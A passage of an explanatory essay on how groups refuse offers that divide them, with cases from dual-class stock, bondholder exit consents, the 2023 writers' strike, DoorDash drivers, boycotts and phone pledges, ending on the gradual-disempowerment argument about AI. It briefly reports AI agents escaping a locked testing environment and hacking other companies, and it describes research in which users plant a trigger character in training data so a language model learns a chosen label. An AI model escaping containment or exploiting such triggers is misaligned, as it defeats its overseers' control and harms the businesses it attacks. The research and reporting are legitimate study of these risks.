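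Some people might not want any compensation. Those who expect an AI to govern better than their representatives would count the takeover as a second benefit. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, though support varied a lot between countries. Most people had not yet used an AI chatbot, so opinions may have changed. The question also covered only some of the seats, and respondents may well have supported the idea out of annoyance with their politicians. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everybody in a real town would value a say at $3,000.

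Taken at face value, the $172 billion a year that users gain from AI is about $835 for each of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64. Suppose that using AI eventually led all of them to lose their say in government. If they valued that say at more than $835 a year on average, their loss would be larger than the users' gain. That amount is small beside the large rise in income that people told Adserà, Arenas and Boix they would need.

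The decision is very different for a single user. At the average price, AI is worth $1,494 a year to her. Even if she valued free elections at $50,000 a year, refusing AI would be in her own interest only if there were at least a 3% chance that her refusal would decide the outcome, and she is one of 115 million users.

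## Shareholders and bondholders paid to give up their votes

In the 1980s, many American companies offered their shareholders a deal much like the one in the town. Shareholders who accepted fewer votes than the managers had would receive a higher dividend, the regular payment a company makes out of its profits. Regulators later banned these offers.

### A higher dividend for fewer votes

An ordinary share normally carries one vote on matters such as who sits on the company's board, so anyone who buys more than half of the shares can replace the managers. A company with *dual-class* stock has two kinds of ordinary share with different numbers of votes, which lets its managers keep control while owning much less than half of the company.

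*Dual Capitalization Proposals* (1985), a memo from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to its staff, reported a sharp increase in plans to create such shares. Most of the plans openly aimed to keep a leading shareholder or group in control. Typically, the company created Class B shares with ten votes each, while Class A shares had one vote each and paid a higher dividend, perhaps by 10%. The more common method was an *exchange offer*, in which each shareholder could choose whether to swap existing shares for the new ones.

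Outside investors mostly wanted the dividend, and the managers took the votes. Outsiders who chose Class B usually had to convert their shares to Class A before selling them, so their votes disappeared too when they sold. Other companies reversed the swap, giving a higher dividend to shareholders who traded ordinary shares for low-vote ones.

### Why each outsider accepts

In *Coercive dual class exchange offers*, Ruback (1987) argued that outside shareholders would accept such offers even when the result made them poorer. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The managers own 300, and 700 outsiders own one each. A share is worth $100, of which $90 comes from the dividends the present managers will pay and $10 from the chance that somebody will buy the company at a higher price. The company offers to swap any share for one with no vote and extra dividends worth $3. The managers keep their votes,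 so after 401 swaps they hold 300 of the remaining 599 votes, and nobody can buy the company without their consent.

The extra dividends come out of the same profits as before, so each swap lowers the value of every share by $0.003.

| Outsiders who swap | Value of a swapped share | Value of an unswapped share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $100.00 |
| 400 | $101.80 | $98.80 |
| 401 | $91.80 | $88.80 |
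| 700 | $90.90 | $87.90 |

An outsider who swaps gains just under $3, but he also loses the $10 if exactly 400 others have swapped. He should therefore refuse only if he thinks the chance of that is above 30%. If each of the others swaps independently with the same probability, that chance is never more than about 3%. So they all swap, and each ends up with a share worth $9.10 less than before.

The outsiders also pay for most of their own extra dividends, which are worth $2,100 in total. Of that, $1,470 comes from their own shares and $630 from the managers. The managers lose another $3,000 because nobody will now offer a premium for their shares either, so the plan makes sense for them only if they value staying in charge at more than $3,630.

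After the exchange, low-vote shares are worth $3 more than the others. This difference measures only what one outsider would lose by refusing alone, like the price at which one student would leave TikTok, so it doesn't show that outsiders did well to accept.

### Why shareholders approved the plans

Companies generally needed a shareholder vote to create the new class of shares before they could offer an exchange. Ruback's argument doesn't explain why that vote passed. A shareholder who votes against the plan can still take the higher dividend if it goes ahead, so his vote is separate from his choice to exchange, as in the vote Bebchuk proposed for takeovers.

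Part of the answer is that managers vote too, so in the example they need only 201 of the 700 outsiders for a majority. Jeffrey Gordon, in *Ties That Bond* (1988), gave further reasons. A small shareholder gains almost nothing by studying a proposal that his vote won't decide, so many approve whatever the managers recommend. The managers also control what is on the ballot, so they can attach a higher dividend that the company could have paid without changing anyone's voting rights. Shareholders have to accept or reject the two together.

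Managers can also use a threat to get the plan approved. Suppose the company in the example could sell new shares to pay for a factory that would add $12 to the value of each existing share, but the managers refuse to sell any as long as doing so would weaken their control. An outsider who believes them should vote for the plan, because the $12 gain exceeds the $9.10 loss. He would rather have the factory and keep his vote, but the managers don't offer him that option.

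Ronald Gilson's *Evaluating Dual Class Common Stock* (1987) compared these plans with other ways for managers to get the same control. Managers can borrow money to buy out the other shareholders, but they have to pay more than the market price. Founders can sell low-vote shares when a company first goes public, but buyers will pay less for them. An exchange offer to existing shareholders can deliver control much more cheaply than either of these, which gave Gilson a reason to distrust it, particularly where the managers didn't already have control.

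The main defence of the plans is that shareholders knew what they were giving up and received something for it. Small investors rarely use their votes, so many may sensibly have preferred the money. Some had little influence to lose. Dent (1986), in *Dual Class Capitalization*, cites a study in which managers of companies adopting dual-class stock already owned an average of 48.6% of the shares. He would have allowed plans that didn't injure public shareholders, with new legal safeguards.

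This defence is strongest for family companies that outsiders couldn't have taken over anyway. It is weaker where outsiders could still have gained control. The payment was also sometimes worth less than it seemed. The SEC memo told staff to check whether the board could skip the higher dividend, change it later, or get around it by declaring "special" dividends that ignored the difference between the classes.

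### What happened to share prices

If the plans hurt shareholders, share prices should have fallen when companies announced them. Gregg Jarrell and Annette Poulsen examined 94 companies that adopted dual-class stock between 1976 and 1987 and found an average fall of 0.82% after adjusting for market-wide movements. That is 82 cents on a $100 share, far less than the loss in the example.

However, Megan Partch's 1987 study of 44 companies found no average loss to shareholders. In 2006, Valentin Dimitrov and Prem Jain reported that in 178 cases from 1979 to 1998, the shares beat comparable investments by about 23% on average over the four years after the change. The gains were larger at companies that later sold new shares, which suggests that some managers wanted to raise money for growth without losing control.

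None of these results tests Ruback's argument directly. The samples include companies whose managers already had control, and they combine exchange offers with other methods. An announcement also gives investors other news, such as that the company plans to expand or that its managers don't expect a takeover bid. Announcement returns measure the average effect of a plan, whereas Ruback's argument is that shareholders would accept even a harmful one. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that dual-class plans were usually bad for shareholders, but it also gives no reason to think that shareholders' acceptance shows the plans were good.

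### The rule that stopped the exchanges

For decades, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had required listed companies to give each ordinary share one vote. In 1984, General Motors announced a new class of stock with half a vote per share. According to the D.C. Circuit's *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (1990), the NYSE balked at enforcing its rule and, two years later, asked the SEC for permission to relax it. Companies could already list shares with unequal votes on a rival market, so the NYSE risked losing business if it insisted on equal votes.

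In January 1985, an NYSE subcommittee suggested letting companies adopt dual-class stock if two-thirds of all votes and a majority of the independent directors approved, and if no share had more than ten times the votes of another. In July 1988, the SEC adopted a stricter rule, Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' votes relative to those of others.

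The SEC argued that shareholders were being forced into some of these transactions without a meaningful say. Bainbridge (1991), in *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*, thought the real reason to regulate them was the conflict of interest when managers propose a plan that protects their own jobs. Both problems can exist at once, because the conflict of interest explains why managers make a harmful offer, and the shareholders' inability to act together helps explain why it succeeds.

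The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down on 12 June 1990. The court held that the SEC had exceeded its authority because Congress had not given it general power over how companies distribute votes. The judges did not decide whether the rule was a good one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Allows Unequal Voting Rights on Stock* (1990).

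The ban survived anyway, because the NYSE had adopted the text of Rule 19c-4 as its own listing policy while the case was pending, as an SEC commissioner explained in a speech the following year. In 1994, the main American stock markets agreed on a common, more flexible version, so companies no longer had an incentive to move to a more permissive market. The NYSE and Nasdaq still had it in their rules in 2025.

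### What the policy forbids and allows

Under the policy, a listed company can't disproportionately reduce the voting rights of its existing shareholders. One prohibited method it lists is an exchange offer of low-vote shares. The NYSE's *Para. 313.00 Interpretation No. 2010-01* (2010) and the earlier rulings published with it show how the exchange has applied the rule.

In 1998, a company had shares with 20 votes and shares with one vote. The one-vote shares were easier to trade and cost about 7% more. The company wanted to let holders of 20-vote shares convert them into one-vote shares at any time. One investor had 41% of the 20-vote shares and just under 33% of all the votes. If he kept his shares and everyone else converted, he would have about 60% of the votes without buying any more shares. He would gain a majority once the other holders had converted about three-quarters of their 20-vote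 shares.

The NYSE prohibited the plan, although conversion would have been voluntary and the company had offered to let each class of shareholders vote on it. The exchange accepted that the company only wanted to make acquisitions easier. But it reasoned that public shareholders would have an incentive to convert that the controlling investor might not share, so their separate decisions could increase his power.

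In 2010, the NYSE allowed a similar exchange because the controlling shareholder promised to give up enough votes to keep his share of them at 76%. Outsiders could then take the easier-to-trade shares without giving him more control. A similar promise could let the town's residents accept a benefit safely, if the system gave up any control it would otherwise gain when they accepted.

The NYSE has also allowed a real transfer of control. In 1996, a company in financial distress had received only one proposal after approaching more than 95 possible investors. The investor would put in $45 million and choose most of the board for five years, with about 38% of the votes. The exchange approved this because the company needed the money, two-thirds of the existing directors would have to resign, and the five years matched the time the recovery plan required.

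The policy doesn't require equal votes in general. Companies that already have unequal shares can keep them, and can issue more high-vote shares to raise money. New companies can list with unequal votes. *Dual Class Stock* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2023) describes how the structure spread from family and media companies and became popular with founders. *A Private Ordering Defense of a Company's Right to Use Dual Class* (Sharfman, 2018) discusses Snap, the owner of Snapchat, which sold shares with no votes to the public.

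A person who buys a share without votes gives up no existing influence and can pay less for that reason. This answers Gilson's worry about managers who don't pay for control, but it doesn't stop control from becoming concentrated. Gordon wrote in *Dual Class Common Stock* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that early opponents of unequal votes feared bankers' excessive control over American business. That harm falls on people outside the company, and a fair share price doesn't compensate them.

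The policy shows that an outside rule can remove an offer that divides a group without taking away the benefit the group wanted. A company can still pay a higher dividend, but it can't make shareholders compete for it by giving up their votes.

### Bondholders who vote on their way out

Companies have made a harsher kind of offer to their lenders. A bond is a tradable piece of a loan, and its contract usually protects bondholders by limiting what the borrower can do, for example by restricting further debt. Bondholders can often change these protections by majority vote. In an exchange with *exit consents*, a borrower offers to replace the old bonds with cash or new bonds, but anyone who accepts must also vote to remove protections from the old ones. Those who accept give up their old bonds, so the change affects only those who refused.

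Coffee and Klein (1991), in *Bondholder Coercion*, describe this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a bond is worth $500 with its protections and $300 without them, and the company offers $400. If most holders accept, a holder who refuses is left with $300, so he should accept too. If most refuse, he does better to keep his $500 bond, so on these figures it isn't a strict prisoner's dilemma. But he should refuse only if he thinks it more likely than not that most others will, and the company can rely on him to doubt that.

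In the dual-class exchange, all shareholders lost the chance of a takeover, including those who accepted. Exit consents instead harm the bondholders who refuse, so the company can pay less to get bondholders to accept, as in Segal's model.

Coffee and Klein did not conclude that all such pressure is bad. Suppose instead that the company will go bankrupt unless most holders accept $450 for each bond, and that bankruptcy would leave them with $350 per bond. If most accept, the company recovers and each refuser's bond is worth $900. Each holder therefore wants to hold out while the others accept, but if they all hold out, they get only $350 per bond. An exit consent that cut the value of a refuser's bond to $400 would persuade them all to accept, and they would get $100 more per bond than in bankruptcy.

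Refusals were an obstacle to such rescues. Coffee and Klein cite a survey by the bank Salomon Brothers that counted 31 exchange offers for high-yield bonds announced in 1990, only 15 of which were completed that year. In at least 26 transactions, borrowers had asked bondholders to vote on changing the terms. Some refusals came from investors who bought up distressed bonds and demanded a better price, so a single holder could sometimes decide the outcome.

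American bankruptcy law offers another way to deal with holdouts. A company can negotiate a plan before it files for bankruptcy and put it to a vote. The plan can bind everyone in a class on the same terms if more than half of the voters in that class approve it and they hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted. As with Bebchuk's separate vote, each bondholder can then simply vote for the result he prefers. Southland, which owned the 7-Eleven shops, was one of several companies that turned to such a plan in 1990 after an exchange offer failed.

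### Two courts and two kinds of threat

In *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), a Delaware court considered whether exit consents were lawful. Oak had lost more than $335 million in under four years. Allied-Signal agreed to buy part of Oak's business and invest in the rest, provided that the holders of at least 85% of Oak's debt accepted an exchange. Those who accepted also had to agree to remove financial protections from the old bonds. Katz, a bondholder, said this was coercive and broke Oak's duty to act in good faith.

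Chancellor William Allen refused to stop the exchange. He held that Oak owed bondholders what their contract promised and no broader duty of loyalty. He asked whether the people who wrote the contract would clearly have forbidden this offer if they had thought of it, and found no sign that they would have. The contract allowed bondholders to change the protections, and Oak had made the same offer to all of them. The contract barred Oak from voting bonds it owned, but the holders who agreed to the exchange still owned theirs when they voted.

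An English court reached the opposite result in *Assénagon Asset Management v Irish Bank Resolution Corporation* (2012). Anglo Irish Bank, which the Irish government had nationalised in 2009, offered holders of some of its lowest-ranking bonds 20 cents in new bonds for each euro of old ones. Those who accepted had to vote to let the bank buy back the remaining bonds for a thousandth of a cent per euro. Holders of about 92% of the bonds agreed. Assénagon, an investment firm, refused and received €170 for bonds with a face value of €17 million.

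Mr Justice Briggs ruled the vote invalid for two reasons. First, the contract did not allow votes on the bank's own bonds. By the time of the vote, bondholders who had accepted the offer were already bound to hand over their bonds, so in substance they held them for the bank. Second, he applied an old principle of English law that a majority may bind a minority only in good faith and for the benefit of the whole group. Destroying the old bonds did not benefit their holders as a group. Its purpose was to frighten each of them into accepting the offer, and Briggs compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma.

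The courts differed partly because Allen considered what the borrower owed its bondholders under the contract, while Briggs also considered what the bondholders owed one another. They disagreed more directly about whose votes counted. The threats also differed. Oak's plan removed protections from the old bonds without cancelling the debt, and American law generally stops a majority from taking away another bondholder's right to payment. Anglo's plan left those who refused with almost nothing.

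Companies could still pay bondholders for their votes after Briggs's ruling. In *Azevedo v Imcopa* (2013), the English Court of Appeal allowed a company to pay those who voted for a change, because it had openly offered the payment to everyone and the change applied to all the bonds. English law therefore still allowed a reward for accepting, although it had removed the punishment for refusing. A rule like this would not change any resident's best choice in the town, because the system there offers only a reward.

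### Why investors are easier to protect

A shareholder who dislikes a change of control can sell his shares. If other investors expect the change to be harmful, the price will already have fallen, but selling still limits his later losses, and he probably owns shares in other companies as well. Most citizens can't sell their place in a country at a market price and buy one elsewhere. If they value their influence beyond its effect on their income, a payment based on that effect also won't fully compensate them.

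Investors were also protected by institutions the companies didn't control. General Motors could ask the NYSE to change its rule, but it couldn't replace the SEC or choose the judges. But the NYSE, which had enforced equal votes for decades, began to relax the rule when a major customer objected. A regulator that protected a town could likewise stop enforcing its rules if the system became important enough to the regulator.

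## Strikes, boycotts, pledges and bans

An exchange and the courts protected shareholders from offers that divided them. Most groups that want to refuse something together must find their own way to stop members from accepting. These groups have done best when the other side badly needed what they could withhold.

### The writers' strike

On 2 May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike against the Hollywood studios. Pay and staffing were the main issues, but their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), also wanted limits on AI. A writer who agreed to polish a cheap AI draft would earn a fee but make it easier for the studio to offer the next writer the same job. The guild first proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite its members' material. According to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*, the studios rejected this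 and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

The guild used a vote and then rules to keep its members united. Nearly 98% of those who voted had authorised a strike. Once it began, members could not write for the studios, and the guild could fine, suspend or expel anyone who did. It couldn't punish non-members, but it warned that it would bar strike-breakers from joining later, a serious threat to anyone who hoped for a career in Hollywood.

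The writers also had something the studios needed. Late-night comedy shows, which use new scripts every day, went off the air at once. Studios could keep filming scripts they already had but couldn't get new ones, and from July an actors' strike helped bring the industry to a standstill. The writers' refusal cost the studios more the longer it lasted, whereas a resident who refuses in the threshold town saves the system $1,000 and usually costs it nothing.

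The two sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* states that, under the contract, AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", and companies can't use its output to reduce a writer's credit. Companies also can't require a writer to use AI, and they must disclose any AI-generated material they give the writer. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that an unpublished AI draft doesn't count as assigned material when a company works out a writer's pay.

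These terms didn't ban AI from the studios. They also didn't settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild won only the right to keep arguing that this was illegal. A studio can still make the divisive offer, producing an AI draft and asking someone to fix it, but it now has much less to gain by doing so. Because the studios had at first offered only meetings, the terms are fairly good evidence that the strike won the writers something they would not otherwise have had.

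In 2026 the guild kept those terms without striking. Associated Press' *Screenwriters overwhelmingly approve a 4-year contract with Hollywood studios* (2026) reports that the two sides reached a deal on 4 April, about three weeks after talks began. The studios also agreed to inform the guild and negotiate if they use writers' material to train commercial AI systems, but did not promise to pay for it, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). The contract runs until May 2030.

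The strike was also expensive for the writers. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) puts the losses of the guild's health plan at $122 million in 2023 and 2024, partly because writers had less work after the strike. Under the new contract the studios will put $280 million into the plan, but members will pay a monthly premium and must earn 15% more to qualify. John August, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee, told the Los Angeles Times in *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding another dispute during a slump. People on both sides told TheWrap they had wanted to avoid a strike. The quick deal therefore doesn't show how long the writers could have held out in a second strike.

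### Drivers who decline cheap orders

Drivers for DoorDash, an American food delivery company, tried something similar without a union. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who drove in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, and urged its members to decline every order that paid less than $7. By April 2021, when DoorDash's minimum was $3, the group had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

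Moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one moderator claimed to have suspended hundreds. But drivers need a Facebook group much less than screenwriters need their guild. DoorDash gave special status to drivers who accepted at least 70% of their orders, and it hid part of the larger tips, which made it harder to tell which orders were worth declining. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies this kind of work, pointed out that the company also paid bonuses to attract new drivers, who knew nothing of the campaign and took the low-paying orders.

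Whether a driver gains by declining an order depends on how many drivers are waiting. Suppose an order costs the driver $3.60 in car expenses and pays $4 at first, and the app adds 25 cents each time someone declines. Each offer goes to one of ten waiting drivers, chosen at random. Nine of them decline anything below $7, and the tenth accepts any offer.

One of the nine gets the order only if the app picks from their group 13 times in a row, which has about a 25% chance. Otherwise the tenth driver takes it, for $5.14 on average. After expenses, he can expect about $1.15 from this order, and each of the nine can expect about 10 cents. Without the campaign, each of the ten would have expected 4 cents. The campaign helps everybody, but the driver who ignores it gains the most. If one of the nine dropped out, his expected gain would rise to about 57 cents. Over a whole shift the difference is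 smaller, because a driver who takes a low-paying order is busy when the next one arrives.

If only one driver is free, the app has to offer him the order again each time he declines, so he can wait for $7. At two deliveries an hour, he earns $6 an hour more than he would by accepting $4 orders. Declining is then in his interest, and campaigners only have to tell him so. Drivers could make themselves scarcer by agreeing to work at different times, but fewer would then be on the road to decline each order, and DoorDash could recruit more drivers to fill the gaps.

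The evidence that #DeclineNow raised pay is weak. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* describes a comparison run by drivers, in which those who declined selectively made $21.15 an hour before expenses and those who accepted everything made $12.41. Each figure covers only about nine hours of work. Choosing the best orders would also raise a driver's earnings even if the campaign hadn't changed what DoorDash paid. Drivers later told KQED, in *Why Some DoorDash Drivers Are on Strike*, that the lowest base pay had fallen from $3 to about $2, so the campaign doesn't seem to have established a lasting minimum.

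### Using data as leverage

People who use a platform also supply the data that trains its software. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked how large a group of users has to be to influence a platform by changing the data they supply. Their approach doesn't require anyone to leave the platform.

Suppose a group of freelancers on a job site all insert an unusual character into their résumés and label themselves as software developers. A program trained on these résumés may treat the character as a sign of a software developer. The group succeeds to the extent that the program then gives this label to any résumé containing the character.

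Let α be the group's share of all users, and *S* the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen résumé the desired label once someone has added the character. The main result puts a minimum on *S*. In the form that Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) give in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, it reduces for a single group to

*S* ≥ 1 − ξ × (Δ + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) × (1 − α)/α

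Here ξ is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already carry the signal. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label for such résumés, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). ε measures how far the program is from the best possible one for its data. In 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that involves ε.

If the program is the best possible, ε is 0 and the minimum becomes 1 − ξΔ(1 − α)/α. Suppose one ordinary résumé in a thousand carries the signal and Δ is 1, the worst case for the group. A group with 1% of the users then succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one ordinary résumé in ten carries the signal, a group needs half of the users for the same guarantee. A small group therefore does better with a signal that almost nobody else uses.

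Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a real freelancing site, training a language model more than 2,000 times. Groups that could change both the text and the labels succeeded nearly every time with fewer than a hundred altered résumés, while those that could change only the text needed a few hundred.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner later tested the idea on music recommendations in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024). They took a recommendation program that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a public collection of Spotify playlists. In their simulations, fans promoted a new song by inserting it at a carefully chosen point in each of their playlists. As few as 60 playlists could raise the song's share of recommendations to as much as 25 times its share of the training playlists. Putting the song at the same position in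 every playlist had little effect.

A blocking coalition in the threshold town needs 501 people, whereas these groups needed less than 1% of the users, and each member gave up almost nothing. But they also gained much less, because getting a song recommended doesn't give fans any say over how Deezer recommends music. A company that notices an odd pattern can also remove it from the data. Both tests took place on researchers' computers, with groups that followed instructions perfectly.

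Groups can also reduce one another's success without opposing one another. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, found cases in which a group that succeeded almost every time on its own succeeded only about a quarter of the time when a second group was also changing the same system's training data.

### Boycotting one AI company

Customers can refuse by taking their business elsewhere. The QuitGPT campaign, which began in early 2026, asked people to stop using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The main reason at first was that OpenAI's president had donated to a fund that supported Donald Trump. The campaign grew rapidly after 27 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Department of War. Its rival Anthropic had rejected the department's terms.

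The organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only shared the campaign's messages. Sensor Tower, an independent firm that tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, while those of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose by 51%.

Many people clearly reacted to the news, but we can't tell from a one-day change how many of them had been paying or how many came back. OpenAI had just reported about 900 million weekly users. Even if all 1.5 million participants had left for good, OpenAI would have lost about one user in 600.

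Within days, OpenAI said it would add wording to the contract against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott may have contributed, but some OpenAI employees had also objected, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

This boycott needed no way to punish defectors, because people who left could get a very similar service from a competitor. For the same reason, it is limited evidence about refusing AI. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude puts pressure on OpenAI, but the person who switches is still using AI, so the move doesn't address the worry that AI in general will gain control of shared decisions.

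### Parents' pledges and Australia's age limit

A parent who wants to delay a child's first smartphone may worry that the child will be the only one without. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that started in 2017, asks parents to pledge to wait until at least the end of eighth grade, when most children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the child's grade have made it.

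This pledge is an assurance contract with no enforcement and no refund bonus. Ten families are usually well short of the whole year group, but they are enough to give each child some company in not having a phone. Families are also less tempted than those in the threshold town to let others do the refusing, because if a family breaks the pledge and gets its child a phone, many of the friends the child wanted to message still don't have one.

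Other parents have made agreements that don't require a minimum number of participants. In 2023, parents' associations at eight primary schools in Greystones, Ireland, adopted a voluntary code against smartphones for children at those schools. In Britain, a pact organised by Smartphone Free Childhood had more than 100,000 signatures by early 2025, according to the campaign. That is about one signature for every hundred schoolchildren there.

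The signatures show that many parents want other families to refuse with them. They are much weaker evidence that pledges delay when children get phones, because a family can sign and later change its mind without telling anyone. The first families to sign would also probably have waited anyway.

Australia has used the law instead. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Families no longer have to persuade one another to keep their children off these platforms, because the companies are now responsible for doing so.

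By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they identified as belonging to under-16s, according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The country has only about 2 million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably dormant. The figure shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children got around the limit by lying about their age or watching videos without an account. It also doesn't measure whether children slept better or were happier. The regulator has arranged a longer study of such effects with outside academics.

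A ban solves the problem of defection by overriding individual choices, including those of people who never wanted to refuse. The students who put a price on TikTok were asked what they wanted for themselves, but Australian children under 16 had no vote on the age limit, and some would surely have voted against it.

### Letters from inside the AI companies

The people who build AI systems have also looked for a way to refuse together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

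SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 by the next day, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted to race ahead. The comparison is imperfect because a company whose agents have just attacked other businesses has its own reasons to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced his company to pause its model training, and it didn't wait for its rivals to do the same. A longer slowdown is harder because a company that slows down alone may lose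 customers and investors to the others.

An agreement to slow down would also need a way for each company to check that the others were complying. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies have a legal as well as a practical reason to involve the government.

Signing the statement did not commit anyone to stopping work, so it was much weaker than a strike, but it gave each company better information about the others. Amodei's signature may matter most, like the favoured player's promise in Cason and Mui's experiments, because his company has a lot to gain from staying ahead.

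Information isn't enough if the people who share it don't make the decision. Earlier in 2026, during the dispute over military AI, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter as saying that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI's managers made their deal anyway. The employees could have threatened to withhold their work, but telling one another their positions did not amount to such a threat.

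### Comparing what the refusers could withhold

| Who refused | What they could withhold | What discouraged defection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters | Scripts that studios couldn't easily replace | A strike vote and union discipline | Binding limits on AI, renewed in 2026 |
| DoorDash drivers | Deliveries that other drivers would make | Suspension from a Facebook group | Higher pay by their own account, but no lasting minimum |
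| ChatGPT users | Subscriptions and use | Little, though rivals made leaving easy | A contract change that others had also sought |
| Parents who signed pledges | Their own child's use of a phone | A promise, and company for the child | Many signatures, with unknown effects |
| Australia's parliament | Legal access to young users | Fines for platforms | About 4.7 million accounts removed or restricted in five weeks |
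| AI company employees | Their work, though they didn't threaten to | Nothing | Endorsement by two of their employers |

The writers and the Australian parliament got the clearest results, and both could impose a serious loss on companies that wouldn't cooperate. Union rules alone would not have been enough for the writers. If the studios had been able to get equally good scripts elsewhere, a strike that no writer broke would only have kept them all out of work. The drivers had the opposite problem to some extent, because DoorDash needed its orders delivered, but the drivers couldn't stop others from delivering them.

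Six cases are too few to show how often collective refusal works, especially since most failures leave no record. Journalists wrote about #DeclineNow when it had tens of thousands of members. If a dozen drivers in another city tried the same thing and gave up after a week, probably nobody wrote about it. Similarly, a smartphone pledge that attracts only six families never takes effect, and a boycott that nobody joins leaves analysts with no figures to publish.

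Some successes are just as hard to see, because a company that expects its workers or customers to refuse may never make the offer, leaving no strike or boycott to study. The studios might have asked for weaker AI terms in 2026 if they had not remembered the 2023 strikes.

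## The argument that AI removes the means of refusal

The screenwriters' strike worked because the studios needed scripts that only people could write. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take this kind of leverage away from almost everyone. Firms, governments and individuals would each find it useful to replace people with machines, and people in general would lose influence as a side effect, even if no AI tried to seize power.

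In the threshold town, the number of acceptances the system needs stays at 501. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each acceptance also makes anyone in power less dependent on the cooperation of those who have not yet accepted.

### How institutions could come to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues think that governments and economies serve people fairly well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they depend on people to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in the police and army, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

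AI gives each of these institutions a reason to rely on people less. A firm that has people check every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that does so may fall behind another in military strength. Companies that gain from the change can then spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to speed it up.

AI can weaken people's leverage even while they keep their jobs. Suppose a worker brings in $80,000 a year for her employer and earns $50,000. If nobody can replace her, a year-long strike costs the employer $30,000. If an AI could do her work for $55,000, the employer would still rather keep her, but her strike would cost it only $5,000. If the AI cost $45,000, the employer would save money by replacing her.

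Tax revolts and protests could lose their force in a similar way. A tax revolt seriously threatens a government funded by its citizens' wages, but not one funded by the profits of AI companies. Protesters have often relied on some of the police refusing orders, but automated surveillance and weapons would not refuse. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring voters, and they might depend on AI to understand the law and how to change it.

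### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or become richer, but have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall.

For example, suppose that people's total income doubles from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000. They can buy twice as much as before, but they now account for only 2% of spending, so producers have little reason to care what they want. If AI-run businesses then compete for land and energy, necessities may become more expensive. Necessities that used to cost people 50, half of their income, would cost 250 if prices rose fivefold, which is more than their new income of 200.

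Some people, like the residents who valued their say at only $400, might gladly accept the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards its own ends. It also makes people less able to prevent the absolute kind.

### Remedies that move the problem

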